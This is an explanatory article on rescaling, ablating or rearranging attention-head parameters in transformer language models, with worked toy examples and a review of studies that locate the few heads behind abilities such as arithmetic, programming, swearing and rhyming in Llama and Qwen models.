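# Changing What a Language Model Can Do by Rescaling or Rearranging Its Attention Weights

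## What are attention weights, and what does it mean to rescale or rearrange them?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Almost all such models today are transformers, which are built around attention, a calculation that brings information from earlier words to the word being processed. Many small units called attention heads do this calculation in parallel. Training sets the numbers each head uses, and anyone with the model's files can change them by hand. Multiplying a head's numbers makes it stronger or weaker, setting them to zero switches it off, and copying them into another head replaces that head's numbers.

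These edits need no further training, and some have narrow effects. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switched off five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, fell by about 41 percentage points on average, while its average on four general tests fell by one point. A developer could use such an edit to withhold an ability from a model, and someone else could use one to tamper with a model already in use. What either could achieve depends on what a head computes and which of the head's numbers the edit changes.

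### From text to the residual stream

The software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, for instance, has 96. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. For each vector it receives, a block computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the original.

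*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is just the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

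*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for changing a model's internals, explains that because the stream is a sum, a researcher can break a prediction down into contributions from individual components, such as a single head.

### Inside one attention head

An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each token by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Each vector is short, often 64 or 128 numbers.

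The head compares the last token's query with the key of every token up to and including the last. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), divided by the square root of the vectors' length *d* to keep the numbers moderate. Softmax then turns the results into shares that sum to one:

`α_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)`

Here `α_j` is the share of token *j*. If one token has a share of 0.9, the head "attends" almost entirely to that token. The full set of shares is the attention pattern, which the head recomputes for each input.

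Next, the head mixes the value vectors in those proportions, and a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, converts the mixture into a vector as long as the residual stream:

`o = Σ_j α_j · v_j`, then `a = W_O · o`

The layer adds the head's contribution, the vector *a*, to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this procedure are separable. Queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what information moves and in what form.

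Program code usually stacks the mixtures *o* from all heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. This gives the same result as splitting the matrix into one slice per head, multiplying each *o* by its own slice, and adding up the products. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) uses the same decomposition for current models and notes that it is exact. The decomposition therefore holds for large models, although much else that Elhage and colleagues found might not, because they analysed only toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks.

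### Two things called "attention weights"

The term "attention weights" has two meanings in the literature. *LoRA* (2021), which describes an efficient way to fine-tune models, uses it for the learned query, key, value and output matrices, which are stored in the model's files and stay the same from prompt to prompt. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) uses "attention weight" for a softmax share, which exists only while the model is processing a particular input. To avoid confusion, we can call the matrices *attention parameters* and the shares the *attention pattern*. Rescaling or rearranging attention weights as a lasting change to a model means changing the attention parameters.

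Other methods change the attention pattern. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents PASTA, which works on selected heads. It multiplies the shares of all tokens that the user has not marked for emphasis by a small factor (0.01 in the experiments), then rescales the shares so that they again sum to one. ZeroTuning, from the paper of the same name (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), raises or lowers only the first token's share. Both methods act only while the model runs and leave its parameters unchanged.

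### Head gain

The simplest edit to a head is to multiply its contribution by a number. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, do this with one common number for a chosen group of heads. If every head gets a number of its own, the update that layer *l* makes to the residual stream at one token becomes

`r_l = r_(l-1) + Σ_h g_h · a_(l,h) + m_l`

where `r_(l-1)` is the stream before the layer, `a_(l,h)` is the contribution of head *h*, `m_l` is the contribution of the feed-forward block, and `g_h` is the head gain. An unedited model has a gain of 1 everywhere. A gain between 0 and 1 weakens a head and a gain above 1 strengthens it. A gain of 0 removes the contribution altogether, which researchers call ablation. A negative gain keeps the size of the contribution but reverses its direction, so that whatever the head used to add to the stream it now subtracts. Su and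 colleagues went from −1 up to 10,000.

The formula looks like an intervention in the running computation, but for a fixed gain it is equally a change to stored parameters. The contribution is `a = W_O · o`, and with matrices it makes no difference whether one multiplies the result by a number or the matrix beforehand:

`g · (W_O · o) = (g · W_O) · o`

So a person can multiply every entry in the head's slice of the output matrix by *g*, save the file, and get the same model as one whose code applies the gain at every step. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) give each entry of the vector *o* its own multiplier, and they note that these multipliers can also go into the output matrix without adding computation when the model runs. A head gain is the special case where all the multipliers are equal. The equivalence holds only if the gain is constant, because a gain that varied with the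 prompt would have to be applied in the code.

Ablation fits the same scheme. Nguyen and colleagues set the output of the chosen heads to zero at every token position, just before the output matrix, and leave all other parameters unchanged. Setting those heads' slices of the output matrix to zero would have the same effect.

Changing `g_h` has indirect effects that the equation doesn't show. The feed-forward block in the same layer works on the stream after the heads have added to it, so `m_l` changes too, as does the input to every later layer. Models also normalise the stream before each block, rescaling it to a standard size, though Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations for simplicity. Halving a gain therefore halves what the head itself adds to the stream, but doesn't necessarily halve the effect on the answer. With a gain in the thousands, one head's output can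 make up almost all of the stream, and normalisation then shrinks everything else to almost nothing.

### A worked example

A toy model with one layer and two heads shows the arithmetic. The example leaves out the layer's feed-forward block and the normalisation. The prompt is "3 + 4 =", and the only possible continuations are "7" and "8". The residual stream has two entries, which the model uses directly as the scores for "7" and "8", in that order.

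Before the layer, the stream at the last token is (0.5, 1.0), which slightly favours the wrong answer. Head B adds (0, 0.5) and makes matters a little worse. Head A attends to the tokens "3" and "4". Its query and keys give scaled dot products of 1.1 and 0, which softmax turns into shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The value vectors of the two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the mixture is (0.75, 0.25). Let head A's slice of the output matrix have the rows (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The head's contribution is then

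`(2 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25, −1 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25) = (1.5, −0.5)`

With everything at its normal strength the stream ends at (0.5 + 0 + 1.5, 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.5) = (2.0, 1.0), and "7" wins. Now vary the gain of head A and keep head B at 1:

| Gain of head A | Rows of its output slice | Its contribution | Score for "7" | Score for "8" | Probability of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0), (−1, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
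| 0.5 | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 0 | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| −1 | (−2, 0), (1, −1) | (−1.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | 2.0 | 5% |

The gap between the two scores is 2*g* − 1, so it increases linearly with the gain. The two answers tie at half strength. Ablating head A leaves the model favouring "8", and a gain of −1 makes it favour "8" more strongly. In a real model, the many later layers would make the relationship nonlinear, but the first step of the calculation is the same.

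### Scaling the queries or keys instead

Multiplying the query matrix changes the dot products, and therefore the attention pattern, but leaves the values and the output matrix unchanged. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) separates each query into a length and a direction and shows that the length sets how sharp the pattern is, with longer queries concentrating attention on fewer tokens.

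In the toy model, doubling head A's query matrix changes the dot products to 2.2 and 0 and the shares to roughly 0.90 and 0.10. The head's contribution becomes (1.8, −0.8), and the probability of "7" rises to 83%. This resembles raising the gain only because the token with the larger share is also the more helpful one here. The two changes clearly differ at zero. Multiplying the query matrix by 0 makes all dot products equal, so head A averages the two tokens evenly and still adds (1.0, 0) to the stream. This leaves "7" and "8" tied, whereas ablating the head would give "8" a clear lead.

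Multiplying the whole key matrix by a positive number has the same effect as multiplying the query matrix by it, since either change multiplies every dot product by that number. Multiplying the key matrix scales all keys equally, so it doesn't single out any token. Govindarajan and colleagues describe a different case, in which one token's key is longer than the others and that token tends to draw more attention from every query.

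In some recent models, multiplying the query or key matrix by a positive factor has almost no effect. Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 use query-key normalisation, which rescales each query and key to a standard length before comparing them. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this step removes most of the information in the vectors' lengths. For the same reason, it cancels the editor's factor, exactly in the idealised formula and almost exactly in real code, which adds a small constant for numerical stability. A gain on the output slice is applied after the attention pattern is computed, so the normalisation doesn't cancel it. This is one reason to prefer it as an edit.

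### Heads that share keys and values

The heads described so far each have four matrices of their own. In most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, heads now share some of these matrices. Go and Park say that Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen use grouped-query attention, in which each head keeps its own query matrix and its own slice of the output matrix but shares its key and value matrices with a group of other heads.

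Sharing keys and values between heads reduces how much data a model has to store and fetch. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and fetches them again for each new token. In an example from *Grouped Query Experts* (2026), a model has 16 heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so two heads share each set and the store is half as large as it would be with 16 sets. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced this scheme in *GQA* (2023) as a compromise between giving each head its own set and having all heads share one. They found that its quality was close to that of separate sets and its speed was comparable to that of a single set.

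Sharing limits which matrices an editor can change without affecting other heads. In the older design, multiplying a head's value matrix by a gain has the same effect as multiplying its output slice, because the mixture *o* grows in proportion to the values. With grouped-query attention, scaling the value matrix rescales the output of every head in the group, and changing the key matrix alters all of their attention patterns. Only the query matrix and the output slice belong to a single head.

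All six models that Bair and colleagues studied work this way. The heads they identified for one task sometimes fell within the same group. They suggest, based only on this clustering, that such heads may use the shared keys and values in parallel.

### Rearrangement, and what makes an edit selective

Rearrangement means moving existing parameter values to other positions without changing the values, for example by swapping the output slices of two heads. Some moves, such as swapping two complete heads within a layer, do not change the model's behaviour, because the layer sums the heads' outputs and the order of terms in a sum does not matter.

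These edits are interesting for controlling a model when they are selective, meaning that they cause a large change in the target capability (the ability the edit is meant to alter) and a small collateral change (the change in everything else). In the toy model, suppose that head A adds the same amount, say (0.4, 0.4), to both scores on some unrelated prompt. Any gain on head A then moves the two scores together and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A low gain would be a selective edit, because head A would matter for the sum but not for the other prompt. The target change can also be an improvement. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, looked for heads whose ablation raises a score.

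Bair and colleagues define a task-specific head as one whose removal causes a substantial loss on one task and a minimal loss on unrelated ones. They measure the loss on unrelated tasks with HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU, four multiple-choice or yes/no benchmarks of general language ability and knowledge.

Measuring only the target ability can be badly misleading. Head 29 in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B looks very important for mathematics, since ablating it alone lowers the average score on two mathematics benchmarks by 81 points, about twice the drop that the five-head edit causes on GSM8K. But the same ablation lowers scores by 63 points on programming and 38 on the general tests. On GSM8K, the damaged model often just repeats one sentence of its working. Bair and colleagues call such a head universal, because many unrelated abilities depend on it, and they filter out universal heads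 before they identify the heads for a task. A small change in other abilities is just as inconclusive by itself. Earlier pruning studies, which Nguyen and colleagues review, found many heads that can be removed with hardly any effect on performance, so editing those would leave the target ability intact along with the others.

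## How do researchers find the heads that matter for one ability?

The most direct way to learn whether an ability depends on a head is to switch the head off and test the model. Bair and colleagues use this as their baseline. They ablate one head, measure how far the model's accuracy on the task falls, then restore the head and move on to the next. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so testing every head takes 1,024 evaluations. With 100 GSM8K questions per evaluation, the sample size they use for their own method, the model would have to write 102,400 worked answers.

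The method with the fewest evaluations selects the five heads with the largest losses from that single pass. Bair and colleagues call this one-shot greedy search. Full greedy search selects only the head with the largest loss from the first pass, keeps it ablated and repeats the whole pass to choose the second, and so on. Choosing five heads this way requires 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations.

The repeated passes can reveal heads that compensate for one another. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how another attention layer compensates when one is ablated, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that, for many heads, later layers partly compensate when that head alone is ablated. If head Q takes over only when head P is gone, ablating Q alone doesn't reduce performance, so a single pass misses it. Greedy search can find Q on the second pass, once P has been ablated.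 But if each head can fully replace the other, ablating either one alone causes no loss, so the first pass provides no basis for selecting either.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) ablated 96 heads of a translation model one at a time, and only eight of the ablations had a statistically significant effect on translation quality. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of a translation model that processes the source sentence. This lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. A one-by-one search therefore mostly tests heads that don't matter.

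### Ablating many heads at once

Bair and colleagues reduce the computation needed by ablating random groups of heads. Their method comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a long list of numbers from a few combined measurements if almost all the numbers are zero. Here, each number is the change in accuracy from ablating one head.

Each measurement uses a mask, which is a list of heads to switch off. The researchers apply the mask, run the model on the sample of questions and record the accuracy. After *M* masks they have *M* accuracies, and they describe the whole experiment with one equation:

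`y = Φx + ε`

The vector *y* holds the accuracies. Φ is a table with a row for each mask and a column for each head, containing 1 where the mask ablates the head and 0 where it doesn't. The vector *x* holds the unknown effects, and ε covers everything the equation leaves out. When researchers solve for *x*, they include the intact model's accuracy as a constant, `β_0`.

With 100 masks and 1,024 heads there are far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of effects would fit the measurements. Lasso regression narrows the choice by minimising

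`(1/2M) · Σ_i (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j Φ_ij · x_j)² + λ · Σ_j |x_j|`

The first term measures how badly the effects fit the accuracies. The second adds a penalty of λ for every point of effect, positive or negative, which pushes most effects to exactly zero. Removing the heads with the most negative effects lowers accuracy the most.

Two assumptions have to hold. Only a few heads can matter much for the task (sparsity), and ablating several heads together should reduce performance by roughly the sum of the reductions from ablating each alone (additivity). Bair and colleagues claim only that the few important heads are close to additive, not that the whole network is, and they include interactions in ε. In theory, finding *k* important heads among *N* takes on the order of `k · log(N/k)` masks. For five heads among 1,024, that is about 27 times an unspecified constant. They treat the formula as informal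 motivation, not as a guarantee.

### A toy case with six heads

Suppose a model has six heads and scores 80% when intact. Only head B matters, and ablating it costs 30 points. Four masks each ablate three heads, and every head appears in two masks:

| Run | Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 50% |
| 2 | A, D, E | 80% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 50% |
| 4 | C, E, F | 80% |

The losses come in runs 1 and 3, and B is the only head that is off in both. The regression also picks out B, because it penalises the total size of the effects. One perfect fit gives B an effect of −30 and the others 0. Another gives −15 to each of A, B and F, +15 to E, and 0 to C and D. In run 2, the loss from A and the gain from E cancel. The sizes of the effects add up to 30 in the first solution and 60 in the second, so the first has the smaller penalty. With the baseline fixed at 80 and λ = 1, the Lasso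 solution is −28 for B and 0 for the rest. The penalty shrinks B's effect a little but leaves the ranking correct.

The same four runs fail to identify the heads that matter if either assumption is false. If B and C back each other up, so that the model loses 30 points only when both are off, then only run 1 shows a loss, and the results give no reason to pick B and C over A. If two heads matter, and turning off B lowers accuracy by 30 points while turning off E lowers it by 10, the accuracies are 50, 70, 50 and 70. But they would be the same if B accounted for 20 points and A, C, D and F for 5 each, which also adds up to 40.

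### Balanced masks and the choice of settings

The toy masks are balanced, meaning each head is off equally often. The standard approach in compressed sensing is to switch each head off independently with a fixed probability, so some heads are switched off more often than others by chance. For GSM8K on Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues chose 100 masks, each switching off 2% of the heads, or about 20. With independent draws, each head would have about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of never being switched off, so about 136 heads would go unmeasured. Balanced ("stratified") sampling switches every head off about the same number of times, which is two at this setting. This makes the estimates more stable, although two measurements per head is still few.

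Larger masks would give more measurements, but ablating too many heads at once damages the model so badly that the effects of individual heads disappear. Bair and colleagues tried 100 to 400 masks and ablation rates from 1% to 10%. For each combination, they ablated the five heads it identified, and they kept the setting for which this did the most damage on the same 100 questions. They tested on the full dataset only after choosing the setting.

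This tuning also requires evaluations. The recommended starting grid combines 100, 200 and 300 masks with three ablation rates, which comes to 1,800 evaluations if every combination gets fresh masks. That is more than testing the heads one at a time. The paper's comparison of methods appears to exclude the tuning, because its evaluation counts equal the number of masks in the chosen setting. The large reduction in evaluations therefore applies to someone who already knows roughly which settings work.

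### How the searches compare

The comparison tested Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks: GSM8K, MBPP (a set of short programming problems), swearing on request, and rhyming. The table shows the percentage points lost after ablating the five heads each search returned, with the number of evaluations in brackets.

| Search | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.4 (5,120) | 20.0 (5,120) | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.3 (5,120) |
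| One-shot greedy | 47.9 (1,024) | 17.0 (1,024) | 59.9 (1,024) | 43.4 (1,024) |
| Lasso, independent masks | 39.5 (200) | 9.4 (200) | 85.4 (400) | 28.3 (100) |
| Lasso, balanced masks | 48.4 (100) | 16.0 (200) | 85.4 (200) | 34.5 (100) |

Greedy search did the most damage on every task. Balanced masks matched or beat independent ones without ever needing more evaluations. Compared with one-shot greedy search, balanced masks did much better on swearing, worse on rhyming and about equally well on the other two tasks. The 48.4 on GSM8K comes from a good run, and the average of about 41 points given earlier covers three runs with a standard deviation of 6.8, so small gaps mean little. More masks helped, raising the average loss to 44.1 points with 200 and 52.4 with 300.

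The lists of heads agree less than the damage figures do. Bair and colleagues measured recall, the share of the top heads from one-shot greedy search that were also top heads in the Lasso. For the top two heads on GSM8K, recall was 0.50 with 100 evaluations and 0.67 with 300. For the top ten, it was 0.20 and 0.27.

Their explanation is that only two heads matter much. Ablating only head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 lowers performance by 35 points. The other three heads in a top-five list can be noise, and they differ between searches. That explains the low recall at ten heads, but less obviously the recall of 0.50 at two, since those two heads are the ones that matter. The published lists help explain the 0.50. In one balanced run, the layer-15 head ranked first and the layer-16 head fourth, so recall at two was 0.50 even though ablating the top five removed both.

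For GSM8K, only these two heads appeared in the results of all four searches. For each of the other three tasks, only one head did. A list of five is best read as one or two heads that matter and others that fill out the list. Bair and colleagues also cite independent evidence for the two mathematics heads. In earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

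Kadem and Zheng (2026) warn in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that ablating a head by zeroing it can put a model into states that never occur in normal use, so part of the loss may come from this disturbance. They add that one head can serve several functions, and that rankings can change with the measure of performance. Two checks by Bair and colleagues make the first concern less serious for GSM8K. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros still lowered the score by 36.3 points, and ablating five random heads lowered it by only about 6.

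### When effects don't add up

Additivity is harder to check when each mask ablates so few heads. At a rate of 2%, a mask ablates both of two given heads with a probability of 0.0004, so there is only about a 4% chance that any of 100 masks ablates them together. The Lasso method is therefore almost as likely as one-by-one ablation to miss heads that back each other up.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a search that estimates interactions between heads as well as their separate effects. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the search was used to choose which heads to keep within groups of three layers, based on accuracy on US history questions. Keeping these heads gave higher accuracy than keeping those chosen by a plain Lasso or the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions between heads in the same layer made up much more of the estimated effect in deep layers than in early ones.

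For finding a handful of mathematics heads, though, accounting for interactions may not justify the extra evaluations. When Bair and colleagues ran both methods on GSM8K, *ProxySPEX* with 500 evaluations found heads worth 41.9 points, and their own method with 300 found heads worth 41.1. They put *ProxySPEX* at a disadvantage by giving it a tenth of its original budget, but helped it by limiting its search to 96 heads in three layers, which included both dominant heads. The conclusions probably differ because interactions matter more when a researcher removes many heads and wants the rest to keep working.

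Researchers can also do without sparsity if they take enough measurements. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses 10,000 masks for each input, each of which ablates 75% of the heads. It fits an ordinary linear regression to 80% of the masks and uses the rest to test how well the sum of the heads' effects predicts the model's output.

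### Matching heads to a concept

Su and colleagues find heads by comparing what each one adds to the residual stream with a concept vector, a direction in the stream that represents the concept of interest. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), doesn't ablate any heads during the search.

They get this vector in one of three ways. They can average the residual stream over prompts with the concept and over contrasting prompts without it, then subtract one average from the other. They can also take a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the stream into many separate features. For an image classifier, they use the row of the final matrix that produces the score for a label.

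The next step is to run the prompts through the model once and compute, for every head,

`score(l,h) = average over prompts of (a_(l,h) · v) / (|a_(l,h)| · |v|)`

where `a_(l,h)` is the head's contribution and `v` is the concept vector. The fraction is the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the earlier toy model, (1, −1) could represent "seven rather than eight". Head A, which adds (1.5, −0.5), then scores 0.89, and head B, which adds (0, 0.5), scores −0.71.

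The highest-scoring heads form the "module" for the concept. Su and colleagues choose its size by looking for a gap in the scores. For four concepts in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, five heads scored clearly higher than the rest. For reasoning, they used the first 100 GSM8K test questions, without the answers or a contrasting set, and again took five heads.

SAMD takes very little compute because the model reads 100 prompts once, while the Lasso method with 100 masks requires it to write 10,000 answers. But a high cosine is only a correlation until someone edits the heads. Cosine also ignores vector length, so a head that adds almost nothing can score as high as one that dominates the stream. SAMD would miss a head that prepares information for later layers if the vector it adds is unlike the final concept. Without contrasting prompts, the average also contains whatever the questions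 share besides reasoning, such as their language and format.

*Head Pursuit* (2025) uses a related method, matching pursuit, to find heads tied to a domain such as colours or numbers. The algorithm rebuilds a signal, in this case the model's internal vectors, from as few given directions as possible.

### Scoring heads from their attention patterns

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, start from attention patterns. They had StarCoder2 models fill gaps in Java code and collected 10,000 attempts for each kind of gap, half of them correct. An image model turned each head's attention pattern into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted each head's vectors into types. A classifier then learned to predict from these types whether an attempt was correct. The researchers ranked the heads by SHAP values, which divide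 the difference between a prediction and the typical prediction among the inputs, according to each input's average effect. The classifier was right only 55–70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the values explain a fairly weak predictor. The sign of a head's SHAP value is also a poor guide to its role, because ablating a few heads from either extreme of the ranking could raise the model's accuracy, while ablating hundreds destroyed it. The method is best at producing a list of heads to test by other means, and so far only for Java and inputs of exactly 256 tokens.

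### Fitting all the gains together

Researchers can adjust all the heads at once using gradients, which show how a tiny change in each of many numbers affects a model's error. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) give every head a gain between 0 and 1, then adjust the gains to make a target text more probable while keeping the model's parameters fixed.

Researchers fit each head's gain twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head whose gain stays near 1 even under the push towards 0 helps the task, and they call it facilitating. A head whose gain stays near 0 even under the push towards 1 is interfering. If the gain follows the push both times, the head is irrelevant. The fitting takes minutes and doesn't require special prompt templates or a hypothesis about what any head does.

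The results vary considerably from run to run. Over ten runs on syntax questions, 68.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.4% were facilitating in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that several sets of heads can each carry out a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A single run may therefore reveal only one of these sets.

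On mathematics, about a quarter of the heads, some 260, were facilitating in all ten runs. This is far more than the list of five because the two numbers measure different things. Ablating heads in an otherwise intact model shows which ones it can't do without, whereas pushing heads towards 0 leaves a set that is enough to keep the task going. Bair and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a model with little more than its task-specific heads performed poorly. Their short lists identify points where an ability breaks easily, but much of the computation behind it happens elsewhere.

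The searches also differ in what they require:

| Search | Material from the task | Main cost | Gradients | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-by-one or greedy ablation | Questions and a way to score answers | 1,024 or 5,120 evaluations on Llama 3.1 8B | No | Heads that fully replace each other |
| Masks and Lasso | The same | 100–400 evaluations, plus tuning | No | The same, and heads with small effects |
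| SAMD | Prompts or a ready-made concept vector | One forward pass per prompt | Only to train an autoencoder, if used | Heads that act through later layers |
| Patterns and SHAP | Attempts marked right or wrong | 10,000 attempts per task and a trained image model | To train the image model | Heads whose patterns look alike in right and wrong attempts |
| Causal head gating | Prompts with target texts | Minutes of fitting, over several runs | Yes | Alternative sets of heads, if run only once |

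In their basic forms, these searches don't favour heads that affect only the ability being studied. The Lasso regression uses accuracy on only one task, so its output can include universal heads. Nam and colleagues also offer a contrastive version of their method, which fits one set of gains to make the model worse at one task while preserving its performance on another.

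## Can changing a few heads impair one ability and spare the rest?

For grade-school mathematics, the answer is mostly yes. Bair and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For each of four abilities in each model, they used their Lasso search to choose five heads, ablated them, and measured the score on that ability and the average score on the four general benchmarks. Five heads are about 1% of the 512 heads in the smallest models and 0.3% of the 1,920 in the largest.

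The four tests are not equally good. GSM8K and MBPP are established benchmarks, but Bair and colleagues built the other two. The rhyming test has 113 prompts and checks answers with a pronouncing dictionary. The swearing test has only 12 prompts, most of which ask for swear words for a harmless purpose, such as filtering website posts. Its score is the number of swear words in the edited model's answers, as a percentage of the number in the intact model's answers. The search for heads also used about half the prompts in each of the rhyming and swearing tests, so those results partly measure success on prompts that helped select the heads.

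The table gives the change in the target score in percentage points, with the standard deviation over three runs. The change in the general average follows in brackets.

| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −22.8 ± 6.9 (−1.0) | −6.9 ± 1.1 (−1.2) | −73.0 ± 25.0 (−1.5) | −32.7 ± 7.7 (−0.5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −40.8 ± 6.5 (−1.3) | −10.4 ± 5.9 (−1.0) | −36.0 ± 16.0 (−1.2) | −20.1 ± 16.3 (−0.7) |
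| Llama 3.1 8B | −40.6 ± 6.8 (−1.0) | −11.7 ± 3.8 (−0.7) | −80.0 ± 6.0 (−0.5) | −18.3 ± 4.5 (−2.7) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −31.7 ± 9.2 (−0.7) | −49.0 ± 4.3 (−1.8) | −21.8 ± 7.2 (−0.1) | −17.4 ± 1.3 (−0.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −60.5 ± 4.4 (−1.0) | −34.9 ± 4.1 (−3.7) | −61.2 ± 29.7 (−0.3) | −27.7 ± 10.3 (−3.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −23.3 ± 4.7 (−0.2) | −36.0 ± 0.0 (−2.2) | −32.6 ± 30.2 (−1.4) | −30.1 ± 10.7 (−2.6) |

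In all 24 cases, the target score fell at least five times as far as the general average. The results are clearest for mathematics, because every model's math score fell a lot and no general average fell by more than 1.3 points. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 82.6% to 22.1% on GSM8K.

The effect on programming depends on the model family. The edited Qwen models could hardly write a working program. The 14B model's score fell from 36% to zero and the 3B model's from 53.6% to 4.6%, while the Llama models lost only about a fifth of their scores. The change in other abilities was also sometimes larger. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 3.7 points on average but about 9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short text. Ablating that model's rhyming heads lowered its HellaSwag score by about 10 points.

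Swearing had the largest loss, 80 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and the noisiest results, with standard deviations of up to 30 points. In one run on the 8B model, ablating a single head (head 2 in layer 11) cut the number of swear words by 82%. But this may not be a loss of ability, because counting swear words can't distinguish a model that has lost the vocabulary from one that now refuses to use it. None of the searches found heads whose ablation greatly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of hazardous knowledge.

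Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their abilities more strongly in a few heads, but their figures support this only weakly. On GSM8K, the 8B Llama lost no more points than the 3B one, and the 14B Qwen lost far fewer than the 7B one. As a share of the starting score, the loss in the Llama models shrank with size, from 69% in the 1B model to 62% in the 3B and 52% in the 8B. However, five heads are a smaller part of a larger model, so an equal loss from five heads suggests stronger concentration there.

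### The two heads behind most of the mathematics result

Most of the loss in Llama 3.1 8B comes from the two heads that every search found. Head 21 in layer 16 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation, and head 13 in layer 15 tends to attend to the second. In one run, ablating only the top-ranked head, apparently the one in layer 15, lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points and left the general average unchanged.

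Ablating heads one at a time ranked the layer-16 head even higher. Ablating both heads caused a 35-point loss, well below the sum of their separate effects. This may be because a calculation goes wrong if either number is missing, so losing the other as well does little further harm.

If these heads fetch the numbers for a calculation, ablating them should hurt bare calculations at least as much as word problems, and Bair and colleagues found that it does. Ablating the heads they chose using GSM8K lowered the score on Arithmetic, a test of bare calculations, by 60.2 points from 85.3%. Ablating heads chosen using Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points and the general average by only 0.2. Ablating these heads therefore seems to impair calculation more than mathematical reasoning in general.

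Ablating the MBPP heads also lowered the score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, by 15.9 points. But the effect doesn't always carry over to a related test. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama, ablating the GSM8K heads reduced the GSM8K score from 32.9% to 10.1% but the Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so those heads mostly contribute something other than calculation to solving word problems.

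### Universal heads

The results above exclude the universal heads, which Bair and colleagues ablated one at a time. They found these heads in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first two layers (numbered 0 and 1). The table shows a selection of the results, with changes in percentage points. Mathematics averages GSM8K and Arithmetic, and programming averages MBPP and HumanEval.

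| Model and head | Mathematics | Programming | Swearing and rhyming | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 0, head 31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 1, head 31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 1, head 23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 1, head 31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −2.2 | −23.8 |
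| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 0, head 3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
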